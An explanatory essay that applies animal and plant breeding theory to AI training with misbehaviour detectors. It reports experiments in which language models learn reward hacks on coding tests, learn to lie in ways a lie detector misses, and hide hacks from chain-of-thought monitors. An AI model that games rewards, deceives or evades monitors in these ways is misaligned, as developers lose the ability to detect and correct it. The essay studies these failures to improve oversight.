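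The heritability of daughter pregnancy rate is only about 4%, so one cow's record is weak evidence about her genes. Breeders could still select for fertility by averaging the records of a bull's daughters, which can number in the hundreds or thousands. A single output is also weak evidence of a model's tendency to misbehave. Averaging over many attempts at the same prompt could similarly help a developer choose among models or prompts, but not decide which of one model's outputs to keep.

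A breeder who had culled the least fertile cows but chosen bulls for milk alone would have put much less pressure on fertility, because most selection in dairy cattle happens among bulls, and female fertility can't be measured directly in them.

### What happens to a discarded output

A culled animal has no offspring, and an output discarded from fine-tuning data likewise contributes nothing to the new model. Discarding an output during reinforcement learning has a different effect, because training only adjusts the model's existing weights.

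Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm. The model answers each prompt several times, and each answer gets a reward. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt's answers, and less likely if it is below.

Suppose a model attempts a coding problem sixteen times and produces two honest solutions, ten wrong answers and four cheats that pass the tests. The reward is 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for failing. The detector catches all four cheats, and the penalty for a flagged answer is 3. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of answer is above or below the group's average. GRPO also divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, which doesn't change their signs.

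| Treatment of flagged answers | Honest solution | Wrong answer | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.88 | −1.13 | +1.88 |
| Discard | +2.50 | −0.50 | No direct effect |
| Penalise | +2.63 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Without a detector, training reinforces cheating as strongly as honest work. Discarding flagged outputs removes that reinforcement but does nothing directly to make cheating rarer, like a breeder who strikes an animal from the records but lets it breed. In the Price equation, a discarded cheat has a fitness of zero when a developer trains a new model on the filtered data, but close to 1 in this kind of training. A penalty pushes that fitness below 1, so penalising is closer to culling here than discarding is.

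The difference matters more when the detector misses some cheats. A missed cheat earns the full 3.5 under either treatment. With discarding, nothing offsets this, so the direct effect of training on cheating is always to encourage it. With a penalty of size K and a share m of cheats missed, a cheat earns 3.5 − (1 − m)K on average. That is less than a wrong answer earns if

K > 3 ÷ (1 − m)

A detector that misses 10% of cheats therefore needs a penalty of more than 3.33, and one that misses half needs more than 6. If the detector also flags 10% of honest solutions, a penalty of 3.33 reduces their average reward from 3.5 to about 3.2. If it misses 30% of cheats and flags 30% of honest solutions, the penalty must be more than about 4.3, and the average reward for honest solutions falls to 2.2.

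### One loophole, both treatments

A 2025 experiment compared discarding flagged outputs with penalising them, using the coding loophole described earlier, where a model can pass by redefining the function that tests its answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems using GRPO for 200 steps, with sixteen attempts at each problem and three runs for most set-ups. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed only the model's own version of the tests.

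Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. Without intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked in about 79% of its answers to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still redefined the test function. The researchers called these attempted hacks and meant their detectors to catch only successful hacks.

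#### With a perfect detector

When the researchers used the real tests as the detector, penalties brought hacking down to about 0%, the same as before training. Discarding left it at 0.9%, which surprised the researchers, who had expected a perfect filter to remove hacking completely. Hacking slowly increased during the discarding runs even though no hack had contributed to training.

Actual hacks probably became more common because attempted hacks did. The attempts passed the real tests, so the filter kept them and training rewarded them fully. Breeders call this a correlated response, in which selection for one trait also changes a related trait. Soubki and colleagues produced the same kind of effect in a simulation that used a table of 8,192 possible prompt–answer pairs instead of a neural network. They gave some answers a trait that did not affect the reward but was more common among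 good answers, and the trait spread as training favoured good answers.

The penalty runs also kept the attempted hacks and rewarded them, but the penalty directly discouraged hacking, and few of those runs showed any increase. Both treatments also produced models that were better at programming than those trained on a version of the task with no loophole. The researchers could not fully explain this result.

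#### With imperfect detectors

The researchers then tried four weaker detectors. Two were the perfect detector with some verdicts flipped at random, which reduced its accuracy to 90% in one and 70% in the other. The other two were an activation probe and a language model acting as a judge.

In most runs, the model either hardly hacked at all or ended up hacking in 40–60% of its answers. Each treatment was run three times with each of five detectors. Hacking exceeded 20% in 4 of the 15 runs with discarding and 1 of the 15 with a penalty. If the two treatments were equally risky, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The direction of the difference agrees with the arithmetic of rewards, but the counts alone are weak evidence that penalising is less risky.

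The contrast between penalising and discarding was clearest with the judge. It caught roughly 85–95% of hacks, but its accuracy during training was only about 50% because it also flagged a lot of honest work. Penalising the outputs it flagged still protected the model from learning to hack. When the researchers discarded those outputs instead, the model learned to hack in two of three runs.

At equal detector accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more of the coding test problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Wrongly penalising a good answer teaches the model to avoid it, while wrongly discarding one only shrinks the batch. GRPO gives one reward to the whole answer, so the training signal doesn't show which part caused the penalty. Under both methods, models trained with more accurate detectors were better at coding.

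Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of hacking. The probe was right only 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it brought hacking to 0% in all three runs. Penalties based on the 90% accurate detector left an average of 15%, because hacking broke out in one run. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to precursors of hacking. This would fit the threshold model, in which a score that also picks out answers close to misbehaving can beat perfect labels. The difference could also be luck, since there were only three runs per detector.

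#### How the failures happened

In one failed run with discarding, the probe came to flag more than half of the outputs. This left few answers in each batch, and correct answers were rare, so each hack the probe missed had a larger effect on the model. Breeders have a related worry about very small breeding populations, but their problem is chance, whereas in this run the reward favoured the missed hacks.

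In the failed run with a penalty, the index weight was too small. The detector missed 10% of hacks, and the penalty was 3, below the minimum of 3.33. A hack therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for a wrong answer. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of the outputs. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1 and probably prevented hacks from spreading, though with some harm to honest answers.

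In the runs where hacking broke out, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training, but it changed little in the others. The researchers saw some signs that models were learning to get past the detectors, but they had too few such runs to be sure. Discarding and penalising flagged outputs could both encourage this, since a missed hack earns more reward than a caught one, and the gap is larger with a penalty.

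These results all come from short runs with one small model and one loophole, with the model's written reasoning switched off. They support penalising flagged outputs over discarding them when the detector catches most hacks, and they show that a single run can be misleading.

### A lie detector in the labelling process

Developers can also use a detector less directly, to influence the comparisons in preference learning. In this method, people or models compare pairs of answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests this use with a lie detector.

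The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one conversation, a company's app has shown unsuitable content to children, and its finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation.

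Cundy and Gleave's simulated labellers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, so they chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time but seldom chose a detected one. The detector was an activation probe trained on 5% of the data. Cundy and Gleave varied its sensitivity, the share of lies it catches, by moving its threshold.

This arrangement is a penalty in the sense used here, because a caught lie stays in the data with a low value. It also still rewards successful lying, as the coding task does hacks.

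#### GRPO and DPO

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. The language model then wrote several new answers to each question, and training reinforced the ones that the reward model scored above the group's average. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for the same text differ.

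The other method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. It trains the language model on the fixed pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model writes nothing during training, so the method can't try out new answers.

The results differed sharply.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
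|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% once the detector's sensitivity fell below roughly 70–75%, whereas with DPO it rose gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed under 25% for realistic detectors.

With the 82% detector, the DPO model lied 15% of the time. This is close to simple imitation, since Cundy and Gleave's figures imply that a model that lied exactly as often as the labellers preferred lies would have lied about 17% of the time.

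GRPO produced far more lying than the average value of a lie would suggest. If the detector catches a share s of lies, an average lie is worth

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so lying at random earns more only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a sensitivity of 57%, an average lie earns about 0.3. But the model trained with that detector lied in nearly every answer, and almost all its lies scored below the detector's threshold. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with the highest reward, so it had selected for lies that the detector missed.

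#### The pull towards the starting model

The coefficient β mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a sensitivity of about 70%, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and raising β brought deception close to zero. At a sensitivity of about 91%, β mattered much less, and it had no significant effect on DPO.

Breeders have no exact equivalent of β, the strength of the pull towards the original model. The nearest practice is to keep crossing back to the original stock, which slows every change, good or bad, and helps only if that stock is sound. The Llama models had already been trained for honesty, so a model that stayed close to them stayed fairly honest. A strong pull towards a model that already cheats would preserve the cheating.

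Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and methods such as DPO that limit exploration. But methods that learn from a model's own fresh answers usually perform better overall than DPO, and, as noted earlier, a model's own answers may be safer than either answer in the fixed pairs that DPO trains on.

The experiment used one dataset, fixed rules in place of human labellers, and at least two runs per setting. A language model judged whether the final answers were deceptive, and agreed with people 91% of the time. A more exact reward model generally led to more deception for the same detector, and model size had no clear effect between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The experiment didn't test discarding. A developer who dropped every pair in which the detector flagged a lie would keep the pairs whose lies it missed,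 and the labellers would prefer the lie in most of those. That could well be worse than penalising caught lies, but nobody has compared the two.

### Penalties on written reasoning

A detector may read what a model writes about its plans instead of checking what it does. A penalty then applies to the written plan, and the model can avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

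In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), Baker and colleagues report that a frontier model in training often stated its intention to subvert a task in its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out. GPT-4o, given only a suitable prompt, was very effective at spotting reward hacking from that reasoning. They then used such a monitor to penalise reasoning that revealed a plan to hack. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, a result known as obfuscated reward hacking.

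Google later saw a similar effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
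| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

If the features in the second row are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 1.26 times as many at the end, although the first row alone might suggest that hacking had fallen by more than half. Unmentioned hacks would then have increased about fourfold (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2), while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%. These estimates are rough because a feature associated with hacking does not confirm that a hack occurred.

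Discarding flagged outputs would not avoid the problem. If a developer removes every output whose reasoning mentions a hack, the hacks that remain are the unmentioned ones, and training still rewards them. The pressure towards unmentioned hacks should be weaker than with a penalty, since discarding doesn't discourage the mention itself. Google's run didn't compare the two methods, so how much weaker is unknown.

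### Which results correlated response explains

The correlated response formula accounts well for the 0.9% of hacking that remained after perfect screening. Attempted and successful hacks plausibly share much of what training passes on, so rewarding attempts also increased successful hacks. The formula also accounts for some of the lost coding skill. When a detector flags many honest solutions, its score partly reflects ordinary features of good code, so penalising the score also selects against those features.

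With the index added, the theory also covers the weak penalty. The penalty was smaller than the task reward, so the net pressure still favoured hacking. The same reasoning would explain why hacking rose in Google's run while hacking-related language fell, if the task still rewarded hacks. Similarly, selecting dairy cows for milk and against visible signs of infertility might have produced cows whose infertility was harder to see.

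But the formula assumes that the genetic correlation is fixed, and in Google's run it changed. Hacks that the model didn't mention earned the task reward and avoided the penalty, so they became more common relative to every other kind of answer. Breeding theory predicts that such variants will spread, but not how fast a model will produce them, and a model trained with GRPO samples new answers at every step.

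The difference between GRPO and DPO fits this account. DPO chose among existing answers, and its results changed smoothly with the detector's sensitivity, much as breeding theory would predict. GRPO could explore new answers, and deception jumped from a small minority of answers to nearly all of them over a narrow range of sensitivity, which a formula that multiplies a few constants would not predict.

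It also doesn't explain why runs with the same settings ended either near zero or at 40–60% hacking. The cause is probably feedback, because each hack the detector misses makes the next one more likely, which gives the detector more chances to miss one. In breeding, the response to selection on a very rare trait can also start late and then speed up, but a breeder with a large herd would expect lines selected in the same way to respond at similar rates, at least in the early generations.

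Separating these pressures would require measuring them during training. Soubki and colleagues' Price equation gives the total effect of each step on a trait. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and their co-authors, proposes a finer breakdown, with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In a run with a penalty, such measurements could show whether the penalty was reducing misbehaviour or the task reward was still increasing it.

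## Should the detector be retrained, or held back as a test?

When a model misbehaves in ways the detector misses, a developer can label some of the missed cases and retrain the detector on them. Alternatively, the developer can keep a detector out of training and use it only to judge finished models. Breeders have studied retraining in detail because their predictions from DNA markers also lose accuracy over time. They also have well-tested ways to measure whether selection has changed the trait itself.

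### Retraining on fresh measurements

*Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection* (Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues, 2017) simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding, starting from real marker data on 764 breeding lines. In each cycle, the breeder predicted the value of 1,000 offspring from their markers and bred from the 100 with the highest predictions. In one version, the breeder never added to the data behind the predictions. In the others, the breeder also grew 150 of the offspring in field trials each cycle and added the results to that data. Depending on the version, those 150 were the plants with the highest predictions, those with the lowest, an equal mix of the two, a random sample, or plants picked by one of two optimisation methods.

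Without updates, the predictions were about as accurate as with them for the first few cycles, but they were clearly less accurate by cycle 5, and genetic gain levelled off around cycle 8. Measuring the best plants, or a mixture of the best and worst, gave slightly better predictions early on, but by cycle 10 the choice of plants hardly mattered.

Hamazaki, Tsuda and Iwata (2026), in *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models*, found a similar collapse when they simulated a small programme with 250 plants per generation. Without updates to the model, the correlation between predicted and true values fell to about 0.2 by generation 2 in nearly all set-ups, and was close to zero by generation 4. An update at generation 2 restored it to about 0.75, roughly its starting level. The decline was much faster than in the commercial pigs described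 earlier, where predictions were based on tens of thousands of measurements.

Updates also increase the total gain. In *Optimizing Genomic Selection for a Sorghum Breeding Program in Haiti*, updates raised the final gain by 33–39% for a trait controlled by few genes. In Viana and colleagues' simulations of chickens, omitting updates reduced the gain by 9–55%.

But updating only slows the decline. Accuracy fell in every version of the barley simulation, which Neyhart and colleagues attribute mainly to falling heritability. Selection used up genetic variation while the noise in the field trials stayed the same. If heritability starts at 0.5 and three quarters of the genetic variance disappears, heritability drops to 0.2, and each new measurement is less informative about a plant's genes. *Optimizing self-pollinated crop breeding employing genomic selection* reports that even with updates, accuracy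 fell to very low levels after 10–12 cycles.

Misbehaviour labels would similarly become less informative as bad outputs become rarer. Suppose reviewers recognise every bad output but also mark 1% of good ones as bad. When 10% of 10,000 outputs are bad, 90 of the 1,090 "bad" labels are wrong. When only 0.2% are bad, about 100 of the 120 "bad" labels are wrong, and a detector retrained on them would mostly learn the reviewers' mistakes.

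Old data can also make predictions less accurate. By cycle 15 of the barley simulation, predictions based on only the latest 764 plants were more accurate than those based on all the data, by 0.02–0.04. Developers should be more reluctant than breeders to discard old labels, because a model may return to an old way of cheating, whereas the simulated barley couldn't regain a variant it had lost.

### Where the labels would come from

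Every update in these simulations included new measurements of the trait itself. Retraining a detector on its own classifications would provide no new information about true misbehaviour, so the labels have to come from a source other than the detector.

Human reviewers label outputs slowly. Tasks with a planted loophole give exact labels, but only for the kinds of cheating that someone anticipated. A stronger model can label outputs quickly, but it may make the same mistakes as the detector, and then retraining the detector on those labels would only make the two agree more. User complaints arrive after release and cover only the harm that users notice.

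Labelling also takes more work when misbehaviour is rare. A breeder can learn about yield from every barley plant in a field trial, but most outputs contain no misbehaviour to learn from. If 1% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 150 contains one or two of them, and finding 150 bad examples takes about 15,000 labels. In the earlier forecast for a filter that drops a fixed 10% of outputs, misbehaviour fell to 0.18% after ten rounds, at which point finding 150 examples would take about 83,000 labels. Reviewers would find bad outputs faster by reading only those the detector scores highly, but they would miss the bad outputs it scores low.

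The labels may also get worse because selecting outputs that look clean to a detector could produce outputs that look clean to a human reviewer even when they aren't, particularly if the detector is a language model that has learned to judge text as people do. Barley breeders don't have this problem, because selecting on markers doesn't affect how accurately they can weigh a harvest.

The barley results suggest a way to save money. Breeders usually want to grow the best-predicted plants anyway, and measurements of those plants worked at least as well as measurements of any others. A developer could similarly label outputs that passed the filter, since the next model's outputs will resemble them most, but doing so is risky for a detector.

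### The bias from checking only what passed

Dairy breeders traditionally judged a young bull by his daughters' records. Now they often select young bulls by their genetic markers first, and only the selected bulls have daughters. In *Accounting for genomic pre-selection in national BLUP evaluations in dairy cattle*, Patry and Ducrocq (2011) used simulation to show how this affects the conventional evaluation, which uses daughters' records and pedigrees.

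A bull inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so the evaluation assumes that bulls are, on average, as good as the average of their parents. That is true across all the brothers in a family, but not of the one the breeder picked because his markers showed he had inherited unusually good genes. Since the evaluation contains no record of the rejected brothers, it treats part of his advantage as luck and pulls his estimate towards his parents' average.

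When breeders kept one brother in four or one in ten, the evaluation underestimated the chosen bulls by 0.15 to 0.34 genetic standard deviations. The bias was larger with stricter selection and with a less heritable trait. In one set-up, adding the chosen bulls' marker predictions only reduced the bias from 0.146 to 0.138. Adding the rejected brothers' predictions as well reduced it to 0.019.

Some evaluation methods avoid this problem. *Investigating the impact of preselection on subsequent single-step genomic BLUP evaluation* found a bias of 0.20 to 0.50 genetic standard deviations when the evaluation used pedigrees alone, but negligible bias when it also used markers. *Inference about quantitative traits under selection* describes a similar simulation that left out all data on the rejected animals and still detected no bias. Presumably the markers of the selected animals already show that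 they inherited better-than-average genes. This may also be why the barley breeder could safely measure only the plants predicted to be best.

In the first filtering example, 1,000 of 10,000 outputs were bad, and the filter removed 700 of them. A developer who labels only the outputs that passed will find that 3.4% are bad. A detector retrained on those labels will be calibrated to a 3.4% rate, so it will underestimate the risk if the next model still misbehaves in nearly 10% of its outputs. Range restriction also makes any score look less informative among the outputs that passed.

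The retrained detector may also miss cheats that the old one caught. Suppose the old detector caught every output that redefined the test function. The outputs that passed would include no examples of this cheat, so labelling them would give no evidence that redefining the function is wrong. If the developer replaces the old detector with one trained only on those labels, the cheat can return unnoticed.

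The remedy is to keep the flagged outputs and label some of them too. In the example, the filter flagged 1,150 outputs and passed 8,850. If reviewers label 200 from each group, they can expect about 122 bad outputs among the flagged ones and 7 among the rest. Weighting each group by its size recovers the true rate:

0.115 × 61% + 0.885 × 3.4% = 10%

The same 400 labels give the new detector examples of both the familiar cheats and the ones its predecessor missed.

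### A different test or a better one

A developer can change a test without making it a better guide to conduct. Eicher's simulation gives each of a model's beliefs both a test effect and a true value, which separates changing the test from improving it as a guide. The table shows the results of the simplest version, in which Eicher varied one setting at a time.

| Setting varied | Final share of deceptive beliefs | Final average true value |
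|---|---|---|
| Correlation between test effect and true value, from 0 to 1 | Fell from 35% to 0% | Rose from −0.03 to 0.40 |
| Selection pressure, from weak to strong | Stayed between 19% and 21% | Stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 |

The final test scores were almost the same at every correlation, between 0.39 and 0.43, so a developer who saw only the scores couldn't have told whether the test was useless or perfect.

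Selection pressure has a small effect partly because this version is designed so that no new beliefs arise. Each population eventually settles on beliefs that were there at the start, and stronger selection mainly makes it settle sooner. In the correlated response formula, which covers a single round, selection intensity and genetic correlation have equal weight.

In the most complex version, Eicher let the test change over time, with new questions aimed at harmful beliefs that were common among successful models or poorly covered by the old questions. Changing the test on its own lowered the average true value by 0.06, perhaps because it temporarily disrupted the population. Gradually raising the correlation between test effect and true value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell.

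The best results came from combining both changes with mutation, which randomly replaced some beliefs in each new model. Deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points and true value rose by 0.12, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher compared each change and the full combination with the baseline but did not test the changes in pairs, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Mutation doesn't help by itself, since in a simpler version with mutation and a fixed test, true value was slightly lower under stronger selection.

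The beliefs in this simulation are separate items with fixed values that add up, which is far from how a neural network works. More importantly for retraining, the simulation assumes that the evaluator improves, whereas the simulated barley breeder needed 150 new field measurements in every cycle to get better predictions. Eicher's results therefore show why a developer would want a detector that correlates better with conduct, but not how to get one.

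### Keeping a detector for the end

Training can't directly degrade a detector that it never uses. A thought experiment from 2025 quantifies the case for holding one back. In it, developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A developer who discards every model that fails and tries another idea at random will need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes.

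The alternative is to penalise the model during training for failing the test. The thought experiment assumes that a tiny change in weights would turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training would probably find that change, so nearly every model would pass and the chance of alignment would stay near 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but this 10% rests on an intuition about training.

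In breeding terms, discarding a finished model that fails the detector is selection among unrelated individuals, because the next attempt starts afresh and inherits nothing from it. When the detector is used as a training penalty, each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so small gains in evasion can accumulate.

#### When the ideas fail together

The calculation assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely because the ideas come from the same research community and the models train on much the same data. At the opposite extreme, there would be a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. Each failed test would then be evidence that alignment is hard.

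| First attempt to pass | Chance it is aligned if ideas are independent | Chance it is aligned if all ideas work or none do |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 1.2% |

In the extreme case, some model will eventually pass whether alignment is easy or hard. A developer who keeps trying until one passes will have an aligned model only 10% of the time, which is no better than with no test. Real ideas probably fall in between, so a pass after many failures should count for less than a pass at the first attempt.

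The test may also be weak. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. Several tests can make up for this if their errors are independent. Two tests like the one in the original example would raise the chance from 10% to 90%, but the developer would need about eleven runs to find a model that passed both.

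Developers also look at the test results and try ideas similar to whatever scored well, so the test gradually becomes a target. This is selection on whole models, as in Eicher's simulation. Experience with ordinary machine learning suggests that it makes a test unreliable much more slowly than training on the test does.

#### When training on the test is better

Bayes' rule shows what a developer gives up by holding a detector back:

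odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

In the original example, this is 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test pushes the ratio in brackets towards 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a better than 50% chance of getting an aligned model even if every model then passed, and would need only one run. If it raised the share to only 30%, holding the test back would be better. Nobody has measured these shares for real models.

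Training on a detector is more likely to help early on, when a model is too weak to deceive the detector and its habits are still forming. But it can backfire. For example, rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes could favour a model that hides its mistakes over one that is mostly honest.

In the experiments with penalties, training against a probe prevented hacking in the coding task, but training against a weak lie detector taught Cundy and Gleave's model to lie undetected. Whether to train on a detector therefore depends heavily on how much misbehaviour it misses and how easily the model can find those misses.

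### Control lines

Good weather or better feed can raise a line's average without any selection, so breeders measure the effect of selection by comparing the selected line with an unselected control line kept in the same conditions. If the average height of a selected line of plants rises 4 cm over several generations while the control line's rises 1.5 cm, 2.5 cm of the gain is due to selection.

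In *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method to test marker predictions. They selected maize for fast early growth over three cycles, using predictions from a single set of field data. They did this twice, starting from different plants of the same traditional variety. They then grew lines from every cycle alongside 105 random lines from the original population, in seven combinations of place and year.

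Selection increased early growth by about two standard deviations, but the largest gain came in the first cycle, and field trials only partly confirmed the gains predicted from the markers. Prediction accuracy fell sharply for the traits that Polzer and colleagues were trying to increase, but not for the others, which suggests that selection was a cause of the decline. In the commercial pigs, by contrast, accuracy fell more for the trait under weaker selection. Adding field data from earlier cycles improved the later predictions.

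The selection rule was also meant to keep the plants' final height steady, since tall plants fall over more easily. But by the third cycle, the average predicted final height had risen by 7.7 cm in one replicate and 15.5 cm in the other, so a single replicate would have given a poor estimate of this side effect.

A developer testing a misbehaviour filter can train the random-sample control described earlier alongside the filtered line for several rounds. Both lines start from the same model and answer the same prompts. Each trains only on its own outputs, with the same number of examples and the same mix of prompts as the other. At the end, reviewers label outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote them. The developer can also run the original model for comparison, because its stored weights don't change. The developer would need several pairs of lines, since runs with the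 same setup in the coding experiment ended with anywhere from almost no hacking to 60%.

The number of labels needed is a serious obstacle. In the running example, one round of dropping the worst-scoring 10% of outputs lowers misbehaviour from 1% to 0.85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, reviewers would have to label about 68,000 outputs from each model. If the filter instead dropped half the outputs and lowered the rate to 0.51%, about 5,000 from each model would be enough.

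### Selection in both directions

Breeders can get a clearer result by selecting one line for more of a trait and another for less, as they did with oil in maize and alcohol resistance in flies. Anything that affects both lines equally cancels out when breeders compare the two. If the lines respond equally in opposite directions, the gap between them is also twice the gap between one selected line and a control.

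The equivalent for a detector is to train one model on the half of the outputs it scores as less suspicious and another on the remaining half. Under the assumptions of the running example, the first model would misbehave 0.51% of the time and the second about 1.8%. Reviewers would need only about 1,000 labels per model to detect that difference. Because the experiment deliberately makes a model worse, it should be run on a small model that nobody will deploy.

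Adding a control line shows whether the two responses are equal. Suppose training on the suspicious half makes a model much worse than the control, but training on the clean half makes it no better. The detector might then recognise blatant misbehaviour but fail to distinguish between outputs that look honest. A developer who had trained a model only on the suspicious half would wrongly conclude that the detector was a good filter.

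### Realised heritability over several rounds

One round of selection gives a very noisy estimate of heritability, so breeders usually combine several rounds. They plot the cumulative response against the cumulative selection differential, and the slope of the line is the realised heritability. If the line flattens, a smaller share of the selection differential is being passed on than in earlier rounds.

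A developer could calculate realised heritability separately for scores and conduct. Suppose labels show that filtering lowered the misbehaviour rate in the data by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points in three successive rounds, 1.5 points in total. If the filtered model's misbehaviour rate ends up 0.3 points below its control's, the realised heritability of conduct is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2. The calculation for scores needs no labels, because the detector has already scored every output.

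If new models inherit half of each improvement in the scores but almost none of the improvement in conduct, training is mostly passing on whatever makes outputs look clean. To calculate a realised genetic correlation, the developer also needs the double selection experiment described earlier, in which a second model trains on outputs that reviewers chose for good conduct. The estimate will eventually become out of date, as Falconer found in mice.

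### Training against one detector and measuring the others

Careful labels are expensive, so a developer may want to use a second detector to check the effect of filtering with the first. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes.

Suppose detectors A and B each have a genetic correlation of 0.6 with conduct. If their mistakes are unrelated, their genetic correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Selection that improves the inherited part of A's score by one standard deviation then improves conduct by 0.6 standard deviations and B's score by 0.36. Dividing B's improvement by 0.6 gives the improvement in conduct, 0.6.

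Now suppose both detectors respond to the same features of style, and their correlation is 0.8. Conduct still improves by 0.6, but B's score improves by 0.8. The same division gives an apparent improvement in conduct of 1.33, more than twice the real one. B overstates the improvement even though it was held back from training, because selecting on A also selected for the mistakes the two detectors share.

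Only an experiment can show whether a probe and a judge that reads text are different enough that one still works as a test after a model is trained against the other. One proposal is to take a set of methods for detecting misalignment, train a model against one of them, and measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains. Breeders would add a control model trained without any detector and repeat the experiment with each method in turn as the target.

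The developer should label the remaining misbehaviour carefully and compare catch rates on similar kinds of cheating, because losing the blatant cheats would by itself lower every detector's catch rate. If these rates fall only for the detector used in training, the others can still serve as tests. If they fall for every detector, the detectors share a weakness, and the developer needs hidden tests or human reviewers to judge the final model.

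## Where does training differ from breeding?

All the forecasts so far rely on assumptions made for animals and plants. Some of these assumptions matter less for a neural network than they seem to, and others matter more.

### Why a linear response needs normal distributions

The breeder's equation multiplies every selection differential by the same heritability. That works only if a plant twice as far above the mean has, on average, twice the inherited advantage. If the inherited and non-inherited parts of height are both normally distributed with equal variance, a plant 10 cm above the mean inherited about 5 cm of its extra height, and one 30 cm above inherited about 15 cm. But if a few plants grow on an old manure heap, the non-inherited part is usually small and occasionally huge. A plant 30 cm above the mean then probably grew on the heap, and its offspring will be barely taller than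 average.

Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *Response to Selection for continuous traits*, derived the exact condition for a linear response under any selection rule. It uses the Fourier transforms of the two distributions, written φ(A) for the inherited part and φ(E) for the rest. One must be a power of the other:

φ(E) = φ(A)^a, which gives R = S ÷ (1 + a)

Two normal distributions meet this condition with a = VE ÷ VA, which gives R = h²S. Most other pairs don't meet it. In one simulation, the inherited parts clustered around two values, as they might after a cross between breeds. The share of the parents' advantage that reappeared in the offspring then depended on the breeder's threshold. All-or-nothing reward hacks might make outputs cluster in a similar way. The equation's errors also tend to be largest when selection is weak, as it is with a mild filter.

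A different selection rule can restore the linear relation. Houchmandzadeh shows that the relation holds for any distribution of the inherited part if the non-inherited part is normally distributed and the chance of keeping an individual follows a normal curve around a target value. A developer could replace the sharp threshold with such a rule, which would make the response in detector scores easier to predict, but not necessarily the response in conduct.

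### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. A detector that occasionally makes enormous errors is the simplest example of the danger. Suppose its score correlates with conduct at 0.6, except that one output in 1,000 has a formatting quirk that gives it the cleanest possible score regardless of conduct. The table shows how much better the kept outputs are than the average output, in standard deviations of conduct.

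| Best-scoring share kept | Kept outputs with the quirk | Improvement if no output had the quirk | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.02 | 0 |

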